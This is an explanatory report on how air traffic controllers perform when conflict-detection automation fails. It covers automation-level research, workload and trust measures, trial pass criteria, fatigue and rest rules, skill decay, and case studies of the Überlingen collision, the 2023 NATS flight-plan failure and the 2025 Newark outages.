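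A controller who trusts the tool too little also loses time at this step by rechecking everything it shows. Surprise can delay a pilot's choice further, as the 737 MAX investigations showed.

Carrying out the action is usually the most practised step, because controllers give clearances and pilots change course all day. It still takes a minimum amount of time, which training can barely shorten. A late clearance may require a steeper turn or a faster descent, or may come too late to preserve the required separation, in which case the controller depends on the safety nets.

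### Does more automation make a failure worse?

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it chose or implemented actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Tau runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent relation) to +1 (the same order).

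| Result | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Performance tends to improve with more automation until the automation breaks down, and then tends to be worse. The tau values measure how consistent this pattern is, not how large, so a provider can't infer from a tau of −0.34 whether controllers will be two seconds or two minutes slower. The workload result also narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

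The conclusion that has most influenced designers concerns the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. For the six studies that compared systems on either side of it, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people involved in decisions if it matters that they can take over. This is sensible advice, but the −0.90 is based on little evidence. According to their table, only two of the six studies measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. One of these studies, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three aids for a supervisory control task with manual control.

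Results also differ between individual experiments. Endsley and Kaber tested 30 participants on a dynamic control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In Onnasch and colleagues' coding of the results, situation awareness and workload both rose with more automation, and manual performance after a breakdown hardly changed.

The University of Western Australia experiment appears to contradict the advice about the boundary, because participants missed more failures of the highlighting tool than of the automation that resolved conflicts. The type of failure probably explains much of this discrepancy. The meta-analysis measured manual performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to resume the whole task, whereas participants in the Australian experiment first had to discover that the automation had failed. People who still make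 the decisions may be better prepared for a complete breakdown, but they can only make decisions about conflicts that a person or the automation has noticed.

| Experiment | Participants | What failed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Students | The expert system stopped helping | Time to decide, and awareness |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Experienced controllers | The conflict aid was inaccurate | Detection of a particular conflict |
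| University of Western Australia | 192 people in a simplified task | Highlighting, automatic resolution or both failed once | Missed failures and detection time |
| Nine studies in the meta-analysis | Mostly students | The automation broke down completely | Manual performance afterwards |

None of these experiments tested a tool that showed a precise, believable and wrong prediction for a long time while everything else looked normal. The closest condition they tested was an inaccurate aid. A sponsor would have to produce its own evidence for corrupted data.

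### Students, professionals and rare failures

Critics of this research argue, with some basis, that laboratory failures are far too frequent and that the participants are beginners. The participants were students in all but four of the studies in the meta-analysis. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) used 204 undergraduates with an average age of 21, so its response times are not suitable estimates for licensed controllers.

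The frequent failures in experiments probably bias the results the other way. A participant who has seen the tool fail twice in an hour has much more reason to keep checking it than a controller whose tool has worked for three years, so laboratory studies are likely to underestimate complacency. The University of Western Australia researchers partly avoided this problem by making the automation fail once, but their participants still had not had years to get used to it.

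There is less evidence from professionals, but it supports the same conclusion. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did worse with an inaccurate aid than with none, and the certified controllers in the US simulation lost awareness as automation increased. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with only three expert studies they could easily have missed a difference. They also recorded a tau of zero on every measure for Metzger and Parasuraman's work, which seems odd given what the two researchers reported. This may be because they counted only statistically significant differences and merged several measures into one ranking, which could hide a poor result on one conflict.

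Even if professionals respond in the same direction, real operations may be too complex to predict from a general trend. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They believe that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should derive principles from studies of complex work. Their argument is a good reason not to apply a number from a student experiment to a control room, but it doesn't justify a sponsor's assumption that its own controllers will do better, because an unpredictable system needs more testing.

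Newer simulations can also be less demanding than they look. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes three eight-minute phases in an en-route sector that the French civil aviation university, ENAC, uses for research and training. The first phase had high automation, the second resembled current operations, and the third restored high automation but added malfunctions. Traffic was heavy throughout, with more than fifteen aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. But participants had worked with little automation just before the phase with malfunctions, so they had just practised the skills they needed. A controller who loses a tool during an ordinary shift would not have that advantage.

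### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

Sponsors usually rely on a mixture of ratings and direct tests:

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISA (Instantaneous Self-Assessment) | Every few minutes, the controller rates workload from 1, underused, to 5, overloaded | A short peak between ratings |
| Bedford scale | The person answers a few yes-or-no questions and then picks one of ten ratings, based on spare capacity | Which part of the task used up the capacity |
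| NASA-TLX | After the run, the person rates mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance | When the workload rose and fell |
| SASHA questionnaire | After the run, the controller answers questions such as whether they felt ahead of the traffic | Anything the controller never noticed |
| SAGAT | The researcher freezes the simulation, hides the displays and asks about the traffic | Whether the person would have looked for that information unprompted |
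| Trust scale | The person rates the tool on qualities such as reliability and accuracy | Whether the tool deserves the rating |
| Behavioural reliance | The researcher records how often the person checks, follows or overrides the tool | The reason for the behaviour |

SASHA, which EUROCONTROL developed for air traffic control, also has a version in which an expert asks the controller questions during the simulation. These questions, known as probes, have right and wrong answers. A controller who believes an aircraft is level when it is climbing will answer incorrectly, however confident they feel.

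Pausing a simulation to question participants can change the behaviour the questions are meant to measure. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), participants monitored an autopilot and took over with a joystick when it failed, while also doing several other tasks. The 24-minute simulation stopped for questions every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, at intervals participants could not predict. Anyone who expects a test that often has a strong incentive to stay alert, so the method is poor for studying a dull night shift, though reasonable for studying awareness during busy work.

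Eye tracking avoids the interruptions. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) recorded the pupils, blinks and gaze of 24 novices in six 16-minute radar scenarios to see whether these measures could reveal workload and the causes of errors. Gaze can show that a controller never looked at an aircraft, but it is weaker evidence that a controller who did look understood what was about to happen.

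SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from a European project on digital assistants in aviation, recommends combining measures because no single one meets every requirement. A measure should respond to changes in the factor it is meant to capture and not to changes in other factors. It should also work across the relevant range, which for a takeover includes the quiet period before the failure as well as the overload after it. A workload scale that only distinguishes "busy" from "very busy" does not cover that range.

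Trust is particularly hard to isolate. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that controllers on a shift learn to trust one another's skills, and one controller said this improves the whole system. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines trust in colleagues, the institution and tools together, because all three shape what controllers do. A controller may rely on a new tool partly because respected colleagues do, or because the provider approved it. A questionnaire about the tool alone could miss both reasons.

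### Good ratings and slow detection

Complacency can produce the good ratings that a new tool's sponsor hopes for. A controller who has stopped searching for conflicts is likely to report low workload, because searching was much of the work, and good situation awareness, because people don't know what they have failed to notice. The controller is also likely to report high trust until they see the tool make an error.

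In Endsley and Kiris's results, as coded by Onnasch and colleagues, more automation went with poorer awareness and poorer performance after the failure (tau = −0.84 for each), but rated workload was unrelated to it (tau = 0). A sponsor who had looked only at the workload ratings would have had no reason to worry. Objective and subjective awareness, or what people know and what they think they know, diverge often enough that Endsley published a meta-analysis on the subject in 2020.

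An average workload rating can also hide a short overload. Suppose a controller gives an ISA rating every five minutes for an hour. Ten of the ratings are 2, and the two after a failure are 5. The average is 2.5, which suggests a comfortable workload, although the controller was overloaded for up to ten minutes. A better analysis would report the ratings after the failure separately.

To assess trust, a sponsor can compare what controllers do when the tool is right with what they do when it is wrong. If controllers accept 95% of correct recommendations and 90% of incorrect ones, they are barely distinguishing between the two, however they rate their trust in the tool. The Solution 53B assessors could not make this comparison because their trials did not deliberately include incorrect recommendations.

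### A sound pass criterion

A pass criterion for a takeover should specify a traffic outcome and a deadline. For example, it could require that, after an unannounced failure, at least 90% of controllers resolve the resulting conflict before the aircraft lose the required separation. This is better than requiring controllers to report acceptable workload and situation awareness, which specifies neither an outcome nor a deadline. The sponsor should set the criterion before the trial and choose conflicts typical of the traffic the tool will handle, including difficult ones.

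Each controller should face the critical failure only once, because the second would no longer be a surprise. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 90%, the sponsor needs 29 controllers if all of them succeed, or 46 if one fails. To show a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it needs 59 controllers, all of whom succeed. With nine controllers, as in EXE-008, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28% even if all nine succeeded.

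A large provider could reach these numbers by adding one unexpected failure to the simulator training its controllers already do. The numbers are far too small to support an error probability of 0.003. But they can reveal a common weakness before the tool enters service, which ratings from nine people who knew they were testing a new tool cannot do reliably.

The sponsor should also run the same conflict with controllers who don't have the tool. If both groups respond late, the conflict may be hard to find. If only the group with the tool is late, the tool has made people worse at finding it. Recording when each controller first checks the relevant aircraft, identifies the conflict and gives a clearance would show which step took too long. Controllers who check late need a better warning or more reason to keep scanning. A long gap between checking and identifying the conflict suggests a problem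 with the display or with the controller's understanding of the traffic.

Complete loss of a tool and plausible but wrong advice from it need separate trials with separate results. If all 29 controllers cope when the tool stops and displays a warning, and 15 of 29 notice when it uses a corrupted aircraft mass, the combined success rate is 76%, which is not the rate for either failure. The sponsor would learn more from the 14 controllers who did not notice the error than from the combined rate.

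## How do fatigue and lost practice affect the argument?

A safety argument can be sound when a tool enters service and weak five years later, even if nobody has changed the tool. Trial participants are usually rested volunteers who know what they are testing. When the tool fails in service, the person who takes over may be a tired controller at four in the morning who has hardly worked without it since training. Lost practice would limit what that controller could do even when rested.

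### What makes a controller tired

Lack of sleep, long hours awake and work against the body clock make people react more slowly and miss more. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) also lists long spells of work without a break, and sleep inertia, a period of reduced performance just after waking. Sleep inertia complicates a safety argument because a nap during a break helps a tired controller later in the shift, but a controller woken to deal with a failure has to start work while their performance is still reduced.

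Automation can make fatigue worse by leaving people too little to do. In April 2024, a panel of sleep scientists warned the FAA in *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* that underload can bring out sleepiness that a busier controller would not notice, and that fatigue is particularly likely to disrupt critical tasks that people seldom perform. Taking over from a failed conflict tool is one of these tasks. A project may therefore count reduced workload as a daytime benefit even though it is a hazard on a quiet night.

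The panel also said that US facilities typically combine positions at night, so that one controller handles a larger area. A risk calculation that takes credit for both a planner and an executive may therefore include a second person who isn't present at night.

### Three hours' sleep before a night shift

Much of the panel's evidence concerns a roster called the 2-2-1. A controller works two afternoon shifts, then two early morning shifts, then a midnight shift that begins on the same day as the second morning shift. This compresses the working week and leaves 80 hours off afterwards, but little time to sleep before the midnight shift.

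In a 1995 study, 95 volunteers at the Miami control centre kept sleep logs. They slept about 8 hours before the afternoon shifts, 5 before the early morning shifts and 2.4 before the midnight shift. In 2012, NASA found a similar average of 3.25 hours before the midnight shift. In the NASA survey, 61% of controllers said they had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the past year, and 18% reported an operational event in that time. More than half of those who reported an event thought fatigue had contributed.

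These figures are old and mostly self-reported, but the schedule is still in use. In an analysis of schedules that it called exploratory, the panel found that 69.3% of the 21,118 midnight shifts in January 2024 began on the day a day shift had ended. Over ten weeks, 99.6% of these same-day midnight shifts followed at least 8 hours off, the intended minimum, but that minimum allowed a gap in which controllers in the earlier studies had slept for about three hours.

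Some FAA studies found that people performed at least as well on the 2-2-1 as on other rosters. The panel pointed out that these studies compared it with five consecutive night shifts or with other rotating rosters that would also cause significant fatigue. They show only that the 2-2-1 is no worse than some other tiring rosters.

### The European measurements

The best recent data come from EASA's *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024), which covered 1,414 duties. Controllers rated their own fatigue in an app for ten days, and sleep trackers, eye tracking and reaction tests confirmed that the ratings were valid. Controllers reached a critical level of fatigue in 5.6% of duties, which the researchers considered a low to moderate risk compared with other professions.

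The risk varied a good deal with the conditions:

| Condition | Change in the risk of critical fatigue |
|---|---|
| Night duty | +253% |
| Difficult weather | +192% |
| Monotonous traffic | +120% |
| Each additional 10% of sleep debt | +80% |
| Each additional hour of work without a break | +33% |
| Each additional consecutive working day | +27% |
| Evening duty | −25% |
| Each additional day of rest after a duty that runs into the night | −43% |

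An increase of 253% makes the risk about three and a half times as high. The average of 5.6% is therefore the wrong figure for an argument about a fallback that providers may need at night. The weather result also complicates risk calculations, because storms can worsen a conflict tool's predictions while also tiring the controller. An assessor who treats these effects as independent will underestimate how often they coincide.

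The study measured fatigue, not missed conflicts, so it can't supply a new error probability. Safety records don't supply one either. EASA's member states reported no accident or serious incident related to controller fatigue in ten years, and the researchers found only 184 lesser incidents between 2013 and 2022, in reports they judged incomplete and biased. In the United States, according to the National Academies, aircraft lost standard separation 8.59 times per million operations in the 2023 fiscal year, down from an average of 10.33 before the pandemic. This rate is good news about ordinary operations, but it provides little evidence about a tired controller whose tool has just failed, because that combination is so rare.

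### Rest rules since 2024

The panel urged the FAA to eliminate the 2-2-1 and to require more rest before shifts, especially midnight shifts. The FAA's head responded with a directive, FAA (2024), that required 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift. That July, the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, agreed on these limits and added 12 hours off after a midnight shift and a limit on consecutive overtime assignments. The agreement, NATCA (2024), gave a joint group until the end of the year to recommend how to deal with fatigue on the 2-2-1. It also called for a minimum length for rest breaks that included time to recover from the break itself.

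A year later, the FAA and the union suspended the 12-hour rest before midnight shifts for the 2026 schedules. NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) attributes the change to short staffing, while the FAA's explanation in Flying's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* mentions flexibility for busy evenings. The 10-hour minimum rest period remains, and the two sides postponed their review of the 2-2-1 until the 2027 schedules.

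A controller who works from 5 a.m. to 1 p.m. can start a midnight shift at 11 p.m. under the 10-hour rule, but would have to wait until 1 a.m. under the 12-hour rule. The suspension therefore makes it much easier to keep the 2-2-1 schedule.

European rules are less specific. Regulation 2017/373 requires providers to manage controllers' fatigue and to define eight elements of their rosters, including the longest spell without a break and the shortest rest period, but it sets no values for them. EASA (2024) says this is because there was no consensus when the EU adopted the rules. In the EASA study, the longest permitted spell without a break averaged 90 minutes in area control centres and 154 minutes in towers, with large differences between providers. Every provider had a fatigue policy, but only 40% collected sleep or fatigue data quarterly or yearly, and controllers' representatives said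 the measures were often insufficient or ineffective. EASA says on its web page *Air traffic controller (ATCO) fatigue* that it will propose follow-up measures.

A European tool developer therefore can't assume that all its users will work under the same limits. Each provider has to compare the trial conditions with its own roster.

### Too few controllers

Rest rules are hard to keep without enough staff. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 certified controllers. The agency had about 11,000 in April 2026, 12% below that target. The shortfall would be 25% against the previous year's target of 14,633, reported in AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Plan* (2026). Most of the difference between the two targets seems to come from a new estimate of how much time controllers have for operational duties. NATCA disputes the staffing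 model and says it had no say in the new target, according to Flying.

The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainee controllers in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Ryan's *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (2026), but new controllers need two to three years of training after they are hired. Overtime rose from 4.5% in 2019 to 7.3% in 2025, a level the agency considers unreasonable. Canada is also short of controllers. In November 2026, its air navigation provider had more than 2,100 and needed about 170 more, even after rehiring over 50 retired ones, according to CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026).

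Short staffing reduces practice as well as rest. The panel cited a finding that controllers at understaffed facilities often can't complete their training and need a waiver. The FAA now hopes that better scheduling will raise the time controllers spend handling traffic from about four hours to more than five in each eight-hour shift. AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (2026) describes an October 2026 pay deal that includes scheduling guidelines based on traffic. Such scheduling could reduce overtime, but it would also use up some of the 2.3 hours per shift when controllers aren't handling traffic, doing other duties or on a break, which are an obvious time to practise for failures.

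### Which skills fade

The evidence about lost practice is better for pilots than for controllers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise several studies, including one by Casner and colleagues (2014). In a simulator, they found that airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and deciding what to do next.

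If controllers are similar, this is a concern for conflict tools. Controllers still give clearances when they use the tool, but it does the searching and comparing for them. That work is almost entirely mental, so it is more like the skills that the pilots had retained less well.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found a link between recent flying and manual handling. Both studies are observational, so other differences between the pilots might explain part of the link. Still, a provider should not assume that a controller with 20 years' experience will be a good fallback if they always worked with the tool for the last five.

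Medicine offers a closer parallel to conflict detection. After several centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan note that changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

Evidence on controllers comes from a survey that Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, conducted in South Africa, Europe, North America and elsewhere for her doctorate at the University of Cape Town. In a 2026 allAfrica article, she reports complacency, overreliance and declining manual skills, and that automation failures increased workload. Most respondents also used non-standard procedures, or "workarounds", to get past the limits of their systems.

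A survey like this can find hazards that a project has missed, and controllers are the first to know about workarounds. But the survey can't show how much skill they have lost, because they may blame the tool for a decline that has other causes, or not notice a decline until they have to work without the tool. Hendrikse's article doesn't give the number of respondents or the share who reported each problem. She also cites a 77% rise in South African aviation incidents in 2021–2022 as a reason to ask whether automation had introduced new risks, but traffic was then recovering from the pandemic, which could account for much of the rise.

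### Keeping the fallback in practice

The EASA study supports limits on rosters, particularly more rest after night duties and shorter periods without a break. Its figures are associations from normal operations, so a provider that changes its roster should measure fatigue again afterwards. The researchers also recommend naps before duty and, where appropriate, during breaks, with places to sleep near the operations room. A provider that introduces naps needs to decide how soon after waking a controller may take over.

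Refresher training can cover failures that controllers seldom see. Nuclear power has stricter rules on this than most industries. US reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, practise specified abnormal events every year and pass an annual operating test. Those who miss the minimum must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. This is fairly good evidence that simulators can teach a skill, but it doesn't show how often controllers need to practise finding conflicts.

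A third option is deliberate periods of manual work, which Bainbridge suggested in 1983. The FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in 2013. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. For controllers, switching off the tool also removes a safeguard for real traffic. A provider could limit this to quiet periods, but controllers would then practise mainly on easy conflicts and still need a simulator for the hard ones.

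These remedies are of little use unless someone checks whether they work. The FAA's panel counted at least 30 activities in progress or planned under the agency's fatigue programme for controllers in 2024, but found it unclear what such activities had achieved. SESAR's human performance process ends before a tool enters service, so the provider has to do this monitoring itself. Hendrikse adds that regulators may lack the skills to notice when everyday work drifts from the procedures.

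Gan and Gan's model shows why good routine results can be misleading. In their example, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. The organisation sees little reason to pay for practice, so when the checker first fails, its people detect only 21.5%. With a less informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements, but a provider that monitors only normal operations would see only the 99.3%.

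### Writing an assumption that somebody can check

A safety argument might say that "controllers will maintain the skills needed to revert to conventional operation." Nobody could show that this was false until a controller failed to cope. A better version specifies who must be able to do what, how recently they must have practised, and what happens if they haven't. For a conflict tool, it might look like this:

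| Part of the assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| People | Every controller who may work as the executive in a sector with the tool |
| Task | Find and resolve conflicts without the tool, at the sector's normal traffic level |
| Practice | No more than 90 days since the controller last did this for an hour, in a simulator or with live traffic |
| Test | An unannounced failure in a simulator once a year, in which at least 90% of controllers keep the aircraft separated |
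| Fatigue | At least 10 hours off before the shift, according to the hours actually worked, with some of the tests at night |
| Response | Lower traffic limits in the sector if the provider misses any of these, until it has corrected the problem |

The 90 days are only a starting point, borrowed from the US rule that airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. To find the right interval, the provider could test controllers at different times since their last practice. Suppose 96% succeed immediately after practising, and the success rate falls by one percentage point a month. It then reaches 90% after six months. If it takes two months to get everyone through the simulator, the provider has to start the next round after four months.

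Gan and Gan also make this point about retraining in general: it can't help with a failure that happens before it takes effect. In one of their examples, people lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. Capability falls by 10% three times before the training helps, so the initial capability has to be 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times what the task requires.

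The annual test would also show whether the original argument still holds. If all 29 controllers sampled succeed in the first year and eight of 29 fail in the fourth, that is strong evidence that the success rate has fallen below 90%. The provider should report results separately for controllers who trained after the tool arrived, because they will be a small minority at first and a good average could hide that they have never learned to work without it.

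## What have real air traffic control outages shown?

A simulator test can show whether a controller copes when one tool fails. In a real outage, several systems may fail together, technicians and neighbouring centres get involved, and the aircraft already in the sector remain there. Those aircraft matter most for a safety argument. A provider may reasonably claim that controllers can work without a tool in lighter traffic, but traffic takes time to thin out, and until it does, controllers have more aircraft than the claim covers.

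### Fifteen aircraft and a limit of eight

As an illustration, suppose a sector holds 15 aircraft when its conflict tool fails, and its controllers can safely handle eight without it. One aircraft enters and one leaves each minute. To get down to eight, the controllers need seven more aircraft to leave than enter:

Time above the limit = delay before entries fall + (15 − 8) ÷ (exits per minute − entries per minute)

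| What happens to entries | Calculation | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| They stop at once | 0 + 7 ÷ 1 | 7 minutes |
| They stop after 3 minutes | 3 + 7 ÷ 1 | 10 minutes |
| They fall by half after 3 minutes | 3 + 7 ÷ 0.5 | 17 minutes |

Some delay is likely, because somebody has to tell the neighbouring sectors, and aircraft already close to the boundary have to go somewhere.

The first few minutes are the hardest. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs that could conflict, while eight form only 28, and the controllers have just lost the tool that compared the pairs. In an earlier example, they had under three and a half minutes to act on two converging airliners. Even if aircraft stopped entering the sector immediately, it would still hold 12 when that time ran out. Reducing traffic therefore protects against later conflicts, but controllers have to deal with the early ones at close to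 full load.

To test this, a simulation has to start with 15 aircraft and make the controllers arrange the reduction themselves.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich control centre was responsible for both. The German accident investigators' account, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives these times in UTC, two hours behind local time:

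| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:13–21:18 | Technicians put the controllers' screens into fallback mode for planned work |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves the room to rest |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres go out of service |
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet, the same level as the Tupolev |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the Karlsruhe centre, whose controllers then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
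| 21:33:49 | The last moment at which a normal descent by the Tupolev would preserve the required separation |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend; it tells the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they keep descending |
| 21:35:00 | Zurich's computer generates an audible conflict alert, which nobody in the room hears |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
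| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The technicians were changing how the centre divided its upper airspace. In fallback mode, the radar still showed aircraft, but it no longer matched new ones to their flight plans automatically, and the visual conflict alert did not work. Controllers also had to keep aircraft 7 miles apart instead of 5.

The controllers had little chance to learn all this. A memorandum told them to expect fallback mode without explaining what they would lose, and none of the written instructions mentioned the telephones. Both controllers said they had not known about the instructions. The system manager briefed them orally but left out the details of the radar change. Nobody told the neighbouring centres in Munich and Karlsruhe about the work.

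The remaining controller was doing the planner's and the executive's jobs, along with some of the absent supervisor's. He then had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, which neither controller had expected when the second one left. The Airbus was on another frequency, so he had to move between two workstations. He tried several times to phone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system had a fault, caused by a programming error according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The calls took up time and attention while the other two aircraft converged.

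The visual alert might have prevented the collision. It normally appeared two minutes before the system expected two aircraft to come within 6.5 miles of each other. The audible alert, which sounded when they came that close, went off at 21:35:00, so the visual one should have appeared at around 21:33:00. That would have given the controller about 49 seconds to issue the instruction in time to preserve full separation. Karlsruhe's first call, at 21:33:36, would have left only 13 seconds to do so, but the collision was still almost two minutes away.

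TCAS was the last protection, and EUROCONTROL simulations showed that its first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know which advisory TCAS had given them. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so he could not see the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

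Most of the equipment that failed or was switched off had a substitute. Zurich had fallback radar, a backup telephone system, an audible alert and a second controller in the lounge. An assessor who examined each loss separately might have accepted each substitute. But the second controller was out of earshot, and people in the control room could only summon him by phone. A system manager and a coordinator were also on hand for the maintenance, but nobody had told the controller in the control room what their roles were, so he did not ask them for help.

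The BFU concluded that the controller could not carry out all his tasks safely. It attributed this partly to his priorities, but also to managers who had for years tolerated leaving one controller alone on quiet nights. The centre had little evidence that he could cope, because the annual licence check was an open-book, multiple-choice test with no practical part. The test could show that controllers knew the procedures, but not that they could carry them out with several systems missing.

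The accident also shows that the number of aircraft is a limited measure of a controller's workload. The second controller had gone to rest because the night was quiet, and the conflict that killed 71 people involved only two aircraft. The remaining controller was covering two workstations with no visual alert and no working telephone to Friedrichshafen, and one late arrival was enough to overload him. The centre needed to reduce his tasks, most obviously by keeping his colleague in the room until the technicians had finished.

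### The UK flight-plan failure, 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS, which runs the UK's en-route air traffic service, lost the system that processes flight plans. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel the regulator appointed, traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it matched the code DVL to Devil's Lake in North Dakota instead of Deauville in France, which has the same code. This put the exit before the entry.

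The system shut itself down so that it would not pass corrupt data to controllers. A second system took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan and shut down as well. Both had shut down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops, and staff start entering data by hand |
| 09:23 | The duty engineering manager tells the operations supervisors to prepare for disruption |
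| 10:43 | NATS tells EUROCONTROL, which manages traffic flow across Europe, that it needs restrictions |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The stored flight plans run out |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24–18:03 | NATS gradually lifts the restrictions |

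The system typically handled about 800 flight plans an hour in a busy period, while staff entering them by hand could handle about 60. The main control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, because they were normally used to correct the few plans that the system rejected.

Controllers still had radar and radios, and they had flight data for the next four hours in a separate system. The stored data gave NATS time to reduce traffic, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or level. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air instead of entering new flights. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there would be too many changes to keep up with by hand, so it would have to restrict traffic however much data it had stored. On the day, the first restriction took effect after two hours and 28 minutes.

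That restriction could not take effect immediately either, because it worked by delaying departures. It did not affect aircraft already flying, or those leaving from airports outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. NATS then had to tighten the limit twice to match what staff could keep up to date.

No one reported a safety occurrence as a direct result of the failure, and the panel considered the manual fallback satisfactory for safety. This is good evidence that people could do their tasks in this degraded mode, but the conditions were favourable. Engineers noticed the failure immediately, controllers kept their most important equipment, and NATS had hours to reduce traffic. A provider can't use this result to support a claim about losing a conflict tool, because a controller would have only minutes to respond.

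The failure also affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS estimated that manually replacing 80% of the automatic capacity would require about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. The panel agreed that this was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would postpone or reduce restrictions.

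The technicians' performance determined how long the degraded mode lasted. An engineer on call at home took an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that nobody could do remotely. NATS did not contact the design expert until more than three hours after the failure, and the expert did not recognise the fault message. NATS contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. It did not think NATS's engineers could reasonably have found the solution themselves. A human performance argument for this system should therefore have covered how quickly engineers would call the manufacturer, as well as how quickly staff could type.

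### Newark, 2025

In July 2024, the FAA moved control of the airspace around Newark airport from a facility on Long Island to one in Philadelphia. The computer that processed the radar data stayed in New York and sent the data to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines. On 28 April 2025, the Philadelphia controllers lost both radar and radio for about 90 seconds. AIN (2025) attributes the outage to a burnt copper wire.

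Most of the public detail about those 90 seconds comes from the controllers' union, news reports and radio recordings. Fox News' *Air traffic controllers react to FAA tech outage affecting Newark Airport* describes a recording in which a staff member knows that some equipment is out but not exactly which. The union said controllers could not see, hear or talk to the aircraft.

During a total loss like this, the claim that controllers can do their tasks is false. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six miles in 90 seconds. It relies on whatever separation it already had, clearances that remain safe without updates, its crew and TCAS. The safety argument has to rest on these, and on how quickly controllers can rebuild their picture of the traffic when the screens come back. Reducing traffic can't help during the outage, which is over before a restriction could take effect, but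 it can leave more room for the next one.

The next outage came on 9 May at 3:55 a.m. and also lasted about 90 seconds. According to AIN, both the primary and the backup communications had failed. Muntean, in *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes*, quotes a controller telling a FedEx crew that the screens had gone black again and handing them off, so at least one controller could still transmit by radio. The handoff was sensible and took seconds, but it relied on having somebody to take the aircraft.

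News 12's *Brief radio outage at air traffic control facility* also lists a 45-minute equipment outage on 11 May and a two-second loss of radio on 19 May. The FAA said aircraft remained safely separated during the 19 May outage.

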